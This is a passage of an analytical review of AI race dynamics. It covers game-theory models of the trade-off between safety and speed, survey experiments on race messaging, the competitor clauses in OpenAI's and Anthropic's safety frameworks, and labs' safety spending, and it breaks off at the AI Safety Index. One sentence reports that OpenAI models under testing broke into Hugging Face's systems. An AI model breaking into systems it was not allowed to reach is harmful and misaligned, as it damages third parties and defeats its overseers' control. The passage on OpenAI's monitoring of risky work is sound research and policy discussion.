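The models so far leave out a lab's option to delay release. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose its most capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands well. Both states learn over time, at random, so the one behind may catch up.

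Higher enmity never makes this race safer, and better safety technology can make it more dangerous. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader can too. If engineers reduce the risk from 21% to 16%, both states may deploy a version they would otherwise have held back, which raises the total risk.

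The other surprising result is that, when enmity is high, the dangerous competitor is the one that is behind but still has a chance, because it can win only by taking risks. A state that is far behind gives up, and states that are level can each hope to win carefully. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous state to a runner near the end of a race who can win only by cutting a corner.

If these models are right, the risk depends on what sort of race a speaker describes. Saying "we have already lost" would produce less risk than saying "we are behind but can still win", which is a much more common message. The 2021 letter by Schmidt and Work, for example, said that America was not prepared to compete but must win.

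### When the players are companies

Commercial rivalry can produce the same result with no countries involved. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

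In the 2013 model, having more teams might lower safety because a team that cuts safety is harmed by the cut only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, enmity is 0.8, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.63 when there are two teams and 0.31 when there are four.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. The effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, and in a market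 with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer.

The finding that more competitors means less safety depends on the kind of competition assumed. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite result. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Having two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Nobody has yet shown which kind of competition the AI industry resembles.

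Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of AI labs' hurry comes from competing for a commercial prize. In the model, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. The labs move faster without the rule because each wants to beat the others and because each bears only part of the danger it adds, and Gan separates these two effects. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk with and without the rule if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%.

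But the 18 months is an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to race that fast, which attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives can't explain. The model is still useful because it can produce a very fast race without including a president, China or speeches.

Beliefs about whether a rival would ever stop may matter as much as the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop developing for good. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did, but suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never will. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster,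 depending on what they expect of each other. When trust is high, they usually stop.

I think race framing more plausibly works this way than through enmity, because the claim that China will never slow down is about exactly this.

A speech could change it without altering anyone's view of the prize or the lead. Beliefs about the danger also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, presents a second model, in which two firms can speed up, pause and resume. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If the risk is high, the firms hold back to let safety work catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Holding back is harder if each firm can hide its latest models for a while, because one could build a lead before the other noticed.

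### From the models to the labs

Nearly all of these models assume that working on safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". This assumption is plainly reasonable for testing before a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

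The assumed tradeoff between safety and performance is less convincing for other safety work. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 model, a reader objected that developers may need some safety for a system to work in the real world. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files won't sell, so preventing this may improve a lab's score. The tradeoff is strongest for precautions against rare and severe failures, because customers would never notice those precautions. A lab under pressure could therefore spend more on "safety" in total while cutting the part that critics of race framing care about.

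The share of computing power that labs devote to safety may also be the wrong thing to track. In Gan's main scenario, raising that share from 5% to 25% at every lab cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while slowing all the labs to the coordinated pace cuts it to 4%. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, release timing matters more.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is weaker. Labs release AI models every few months, and a lab that is behind can take the lead within months. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to a finish line. A small lead matters little in a marathon, so the formal models predict more caution. But a lab may still hurry if its managers believe there is a finish line.

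The hardest step is applying results about countries to companies, because the mathematics does not distinguish between them. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of the model with luck, describes the players as "firms or states". The published version describes them as states but uses much the same equations. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks of hurrying, and assumes that each country guides what its firms do. American labs mostly set their own testing schedules, so for them this assumption leaves unexplained how a country's belief in a race would affect a company's safety decisions.

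The 2013 model can show how race rhetoric affects safety if each follower has its own enmity. Suppose an American lab leads a domestic competitor by 0.1 and a Chinese lab by 0.3. The domestic competitor's enmity of 0.2 limits the leader's safety to 0.5, while the Chinese lab's enmity of 0.5 would limit it to 0.6. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, the lower limit. If race rhetoric raises the Chinese lab's enmity to 0.6, that lab's limit falls only to 0.5, so the leader's safety doesn't change. If it raises the enmity to 0.75, the limit and the leader's safety both fall to 0.4.

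On this account, rhetoric about China has no effect on a lab whose most pressing threat is a domestic rival, until the foreign threat becomes more pressing. None of the models contains data on which rival a lab's managers have in mind when they set a date. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that offers a hint. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered "I think so." The question didn't specify whether the competitors were companies or countries.

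## Experiments and surveys on race messages

In the formal models, a lab takes less care because of what it believes about a rival. Researchers can test whether talk of a race changes beliefs by randomly choosing who reads a race message. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in their answers comes from the message or chance. This removes the reverse causation that makes the labs' own race talk hard to interpret. But few researchers have run such a test with messages about AI, and their participants were mostly members of the public.

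### What a race message does to opinions

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest experiment, which was part of a survey of 2,000 Americans from around 2018. All participants first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in it. Three of the four groups then each read a short news article, while the control group read nothing more.

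- The pro-race article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The Musk article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The Hawking article gave the same warning, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

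Neither the pro-race article nor the Hawking article changed either answer much. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment "by 27%", though the text gives neither a margin of error nor the base for that percentage. With about 500 people in each group, a difference between two groups' percentages has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the pro-race article.

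The control group is a bigger problem, because its members had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured what an argument for winning adds once people have heard about a race, but it can't show how hearing about the race affected them. It also included no questions about safety tests or about slowing development at home.

People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China, so most respondents don't seem to have seen competition and cooperation as alternatives. The survey's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, gives a correlation of −0.05 between the two ratings. The correlation was only slightly stronger, at −0.12, among people who read the Musk article.

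A poll by America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After answering questions about China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The pollsters present this, under the heading "How to use this data", as evidence that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions.

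The China message may well raise support for the fast option, but the poll had no control group. The same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollsters were looking for. The wording of the fast option also seems to have changed between the two questions, from allowing rapid development to enabling Americans to move as quickly as possible. The whole 14-point rise therefore can't be attributed to the China message. The poll also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of distrust keeps firms racing.

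*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot, found an effect in the other direction. It asked 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where many readers follow AI risk, to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president, with advisers urging a military strike because a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself. This group's estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the control group's on all four questions. They gave a robust mutual pause in AI development a 19% chance, against 13% in the control group. The combined p-value was 0.040, which is weak evidence from so few people. Expecting cooperation is also different from wanting it, and the 38% of scenario readers who authorised the strike presumably did not all favour a conciliatory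 approach.

Research on other subjects suggests that messages about China can persuade people. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports that such messages, whoever delivered them, moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign-policy preferences in parallel. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) found through surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel that people accept higher economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary. But accepting economic costs is different from accepting the risk of an accident with one's own country's AI.

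People who worry about a foreign rival may also want to restrict the rival's products. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* includes a pilot with 199 Americans that varied who owned a technology and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. On a scale where higher scores mean more encouragement, domestic technology averaged 3.5 and a competitor's averaged 2.9, or 2.6 if it was advanced. An American lab would welcome that preference, but it has no direct bearing on how long the lab tests its own models.

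### Asking people to choose between safety and speed

Polls are larger and more recent than the experiments, but their results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a cost. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Support was weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, where 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Neither question mentioned what people would have to give up for American leadership.

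Gallup asked Americans about the trade-off between AI safety rules and speed in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans evidently want the country to lead in AI, but not by giving up safety rules.

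The newest survey wave, from June 2026, covered 3,152 adults. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI remains low, but its summary gives no new figure on whether people prefer safety or speed.

Other pollsters have offered similar choices in different words. In March 2025, Change Research asked voters about strict rules that might slow innovation (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). Balara (2025) reported for Fox News on a question that named China in the option for moving fast.

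| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Maintain safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research | Strict rules for safe and fair AI, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, for innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk rises | 62% | 20% |
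| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the United States | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, before the China questions | Limit rapid AI development | Allow rapid AI development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after them | Limit AI development | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

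The rise in support for speed from 9% in the Gallup poll to 20% in the Fox one may not be an effect of naming China. In Gallup's poll, 11% of respondents were unsure, and if all of them had chosen speed, its total would also have been 20%. Gallup also sampled all adults, while Fox sampled registered voters months later. The word "maintain" probably raised support for caution in Gallup's poll too, because keeping a rule sounds less drastic than adding one, and Gallup didn't say which rules it meant.

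Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 survey that put the question most directly to 2,702 registered voters. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI, though Swartz doesn't give the exact share. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but their support was weaker than that of Democrats and independents.

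Support for regulation also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.2 points, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They preferred even a temporary ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. Their preference for standards was smaller, 66% to 21%, when the alternative was an outright ban on more powerful systems.

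Some of the sponsors want a particular answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members fear that AI threatens their jobs. The headline compares the popularity of two goals, which is a weaker test than making people choose between them. Gallup's result is harder to attribute to its sponsor's wishes, since Schmidt's organisation has strong reasons to want the country to care about the race.

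*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This suggests that the public in China, the supposed rival, is not impatient with rules, though it's unclear how much public support affects Chinese policy.

### Games in which people build AI

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played the role of companies in a two-player race. Unlike respondents to an opinion poll, they had something at stake, because money depended on the outcome.

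1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also pays more in that round.
2. The game lasts at least five rounds. After that, each extra round has a 20% chance of ending it, so the average game lasts nine rounds.
3. The player who has moved furthest wins a prize. A winner's risk of a setback is the share of rounds it played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A setback costs the winner everything it earned in the game.

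Suppose the maximum chance of losing earnings is 60% and the game lasts nine rounds. A player who chooses Unsafe in three rounds moves 10.5 steps and, if they win, has a 20% chance of losing their earnings. A player who always chooses Unsafe moves 13.5 steps and, if they win, has a 60% chance of losing them.

The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would be linked to their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns. In their fullest model, among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. When both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter. The effect of being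 ahead is fragile (p = 0.048) and stops being significant when the model leaves out players' first-round choices.

People who copy an opponent's recklessness behave roughly as the race models predict, but the researchers warn against treating these patterns as causal. They varied only the risk of a setback, and every player had a rival. Participants played as companies, so the game models commercial rivalry, and no one was told that the opponent was Chinese or that their country had to win. A disaster also hurt only the player who caused it. Of the participants, 44% were South African and 11% Polish, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about American executives.

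Role-play exercises come closer to the real decision-makers. In Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Teams divide their research effort between capabilities and safety and take policy actions, and they can keep either secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four were for AI companies. Others were for think tanks, university courses, student groups and insurers, and five were at effective altruism conferences, whose attendees generally know and care about AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

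Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it low priority in their own research. They tended to rush through missing safety work just before the end of the game. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered a delay to the team about to deploy the most advanced AI. No team chose to delay over an imminent safety concern, even when its players knew the risks well. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, at least one team usually broke it.

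Part of that striking record comes from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, and they gave the teams conditions for winning. Unlike a real lab, which still exists after waiting a month, a team that waits on the last turn may lose its only chance. There was no comparison version without China or without talk of a race. The evidence is also based on the recollections of the three facilitators, who designed the game and co-wrote the paper, helped by forms that covered only 17 of the 43 games. They pooled the four AI-company games with the rest, so we can't tell whether people from labs played differently from students.

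### The people who decide

No experiment has tested how race messages affect the safety decisions of lab staff or executives. The closest evidence comes from four sessions of Intelligence Rising, which involved no randomisation. The evidence on officials is hardly better. Surveys of American local officials found that support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, but these officials don't set export controls or discuss release dates with Anthropic.

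Survey experiments may exaggerate a message's effect even on the public. Velez and Nikolovski (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. They concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of persuasion by chatbots, because chatbots in everyday use can't force people into such conversations, as a survey can. Surveys on race messages likewise make everyone read the article about China. Lab staff, by contrast, have heard about China for years, so one more article might not affect them even if the years of talk had a large effect.

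A change in public opinion could affect a lab's release date only if voters changed what officials do, officials changed the rules or the contracts on offer, and the lab changed its schedule in response. Officials may not do what voters want. In the year when 80% of Americans told Gallup they wanted to keep the safety rules, the Trump administration published "Winning the Race" and told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI.

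A better experiment would use people who help decide on releases. Researchers could describe a model with two weeks of testing left and ask each participant whether to launch it. The description would randomly mention an American competitor about to launch, a Chinese one, or none, and half of each group would also read a presidential speech about beating China. If the American competitor shortened testing as much as the Chinese one and the speech made no difference, commercial rivalry would be a better explanation than arms-race framing. Few people hold such jobs, so the groups would be small, and participants would know that waiting would not lose them any real customers.

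## Labs' written safety commitments and safety spending

Nobody has run that experiment on the people who set release dates, but their companies describe in written safety frameworks what would make them delay a model. Some of these frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets a lab relax a safeguard, or not delay, because of what rivals do. By including one, a lab admits that competition could change its safety decisions, and the wording shows what sort of rival it had in mind.

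### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated each model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if its dangers were rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI replaced these rules on April 15, 2025. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model with "High" ability in any of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

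The competitor clause is an exception to these requirements. If "another frontier AI model developer" builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
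- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model does less good when people can get the same help from another. If a rival releases a model that will help a novice make a biological weapon, an attacker whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's. OpenAI's strict refusals then prevent fewer attacks but still get in the way of ordinary biologists.

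But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak, because nearly any safeguard meets it if the rival has none. The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, which gets easier to meet as more labs relax their safeguards. Suppose four labs have equally dangerous models and one drops its safeguards. The other three can each argue in turn that doing the same adds almost nothing to the danger. If they all did so, attackers would have four unprotected models to try.

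OpenAI gave four reasons for the new framework: stronger models needed more planning, more frequent releases needed tests that could keep up, the growing number of labs made it important to share its thinking, and the company had learned from experience. None of these reasons involves a contest between countries. In its list of changes, OpenAI said the clause clarified its "focus on marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what is already available.

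OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the line "we may adjust our requirements", and the next sentence sets out the conditions for doing so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The conditions answered part of the objection in advance, but they don't remove the basic problem that a less careful company can change what OpenAI requires of itself.

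Critics also raised objections unrelated to competitors. OpenAI stopped covering persuasion under the framework, saying the danger did not meet its new criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the update also came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

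In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's rules for accepting remaining risk refer to the size and probability of the harm and the quality of the safeguards, but not to competitors. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including its competitor clause, alongside the new one.

OpenAI's promise about Critical models was first tested in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI stopped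 one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run, while smaller runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the company's first pause of this kind over safety. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's two-week pause is modest evidence that a written promise can slow a lab even when its competitors carry on. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had reasons to pause whatever its framework required, because its models had just broken into another firm.

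### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what others did. The old text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures.

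Anthropic replaced the earlier version of its safety policy on February 24, 2026. The version in force since July 8, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

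Three narrower promises about competitors took the place of the general pause.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
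| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of progress.

When Anthropic has no lead, one careless competitor is enough to cancel its written duty to delay, and the wording does not require that competitor to be American. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. The promise in the first row does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because it requires every competitor to be careful. The third requires effort but not delay. Anthropic also admits that it will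 often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic said it changed its policy because of a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The change was therefore a response to what competitors might do, and Anthropic did not point to anything a particular competitor had done.

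Anthropic explained the decision more bluntly in public. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

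Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark argued that the labs had spent years stalling regulation and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He thought the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

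Anthropic's defenders answered that the old rule was too rigid. Semafor reports that one board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it might pause in situations the three promises do not cover, and in its current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That wording is weaker than the 2023 promise, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it.

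The new policy adds a check that the old one did not need. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

In the policy, Anthropic treats countries as regulators that should harmonise their rules and as possible thieves of its models, not as opponents in a race. It also suggests that developers under a credible shared safety regime would not need to defend their models against one another, which is close to cooperative framing.

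### The other labs

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind set a broader condition than OpenAI's, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework that September and added another set of capability levels to watch in April 2026.

Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model that added nothing to what other tools already made possible would not qualify. A rival's release can therefore lower the precautions Meta requires, much as a competitor clause would, but without Meta having to announce an exception. The Future of Life Institute rated xAI's framework below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026.

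The institute's reviewers also concluded that those four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). When several companies loosen similar promises within about a year, shared pressure is a better explanation than one company changing its mind. That pressure could be commercial rivalry, race framing or both.

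### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei has argued that a country far enough ahead can afford to delay, which turns the contest with China into a reason for caution as well as speed. He set out the argument in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology:

1. If the United States and China are level, neither will slow down, because AI has too much economic and military value.
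2. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead.
3. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for care, so restricting China's access to chips is the better method.
4. A single law can make all American companies slow down together. No authority can do the same for the United States and China.

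The size of a country's lead determines how much safety work it can do without falling behind. Six months of safety work leaves a country with a two-year lead 18 months ahead, but a country with a four-month lead two months behind. Similarly, in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises with its lead.

The main difficulty with the argument is that American companies also compete with each other. If Anthropic were two years ahead of DeepSeek but one month ahead of OpenAI, it could not stop for six months without falling behind OpenAI. Amodei's answer is legislation that binds all of them. But he also said that opponents of American safety legislation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. His plan therefore depends on safety rules that are harder to pass because of the race with China, at least until export controls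 have widened the lead. Amodei conceded that the plan might not work.

A wider lead also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. Labs could use the extra time to build products faster, and a government that won its lead by treating any delay as a defeat might find it awkward to ask them to slow down.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a version of Amodei's idea that a lead makes room for safety. The company promises to delay while it is in the lead, but it measures that lead against any competitor. If another American lab were level with Anthropic, the promise would not apply even if the United States were two years ahead of China. In its first written form, the idea therefore depends more on commercial rivalry than on the race between countries.

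Amodei was sceptical of cooperation but thought the United States should try it. He said that really compelling evidence of danger to every country might change what the two governments were willing to do, and told people who want a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task".

### Computing power, staff and testing time

Labs' safety promises are easier to track than their safety spending, because the few published figures on safety investment measure different things. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that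 month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

Leike said safety had lost out to "shiny products". This suggests that safety competed with commercial work inside a company that had to divide scarce chips between research, new models and paying customers, but it doesn't show that talk of China played any part.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced new monitoring of its riskiest work. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. This figure is not comparable to the 20% promised in 2023, which was a share of OpenAI's total computing power. If the covered work uses 10% of that total, monitoring it takes another 2%, a tenth of the share promised in 2023. The new spending also goes to watching models during development, whereas the 2023 team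 did long-term research.

Anthropic also gave a figure in its early policy, which referred to using 1% of computing power for elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do so that tests don't underestimate it. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make, explaining that specific methods can go out of date. The new standard may be better, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

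Anthropic's current policy requires a published roadmap of safety goals and makes one official responsible for ensuring that the work has enough resources. Anthropic acknowledges that this work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but gives no budget or share of staff for it.

Figures on staff are no better. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups are now responsible for those subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The reorganisation may have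 made it harder to see all the risks together, but it is not evidence that OpenAI cut its safety staff. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public, which is a commercial reason.

According to a circulating claim, RAND found that labs had cut the time they spend on safety evaluations by 40 to 60% since 2023. Such a measurement would be among the most useful evidence available, but the percentage means little without the RAND publication and details of which labs and tests it covers. A lab that automates a test might finish it in half the time without checking any less. The claim can't support a conclusion about race framing on its own.

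Better data would be available if each company logged what it uses its chips for and published the totals, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their hypothetical example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power normally and 20% when the company is deliberately slowing down. They think companies could game a basic version of the scheme, but estimate that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. A few years of such records would show whether the safety share dropped after a rival's launch or a change in political rhetoric.

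### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a regular measurement of the labs. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, among them risk assessment, safety frameworks and "existential safety", which concerns preparation for the most extreme dangers. The summary of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives these results:

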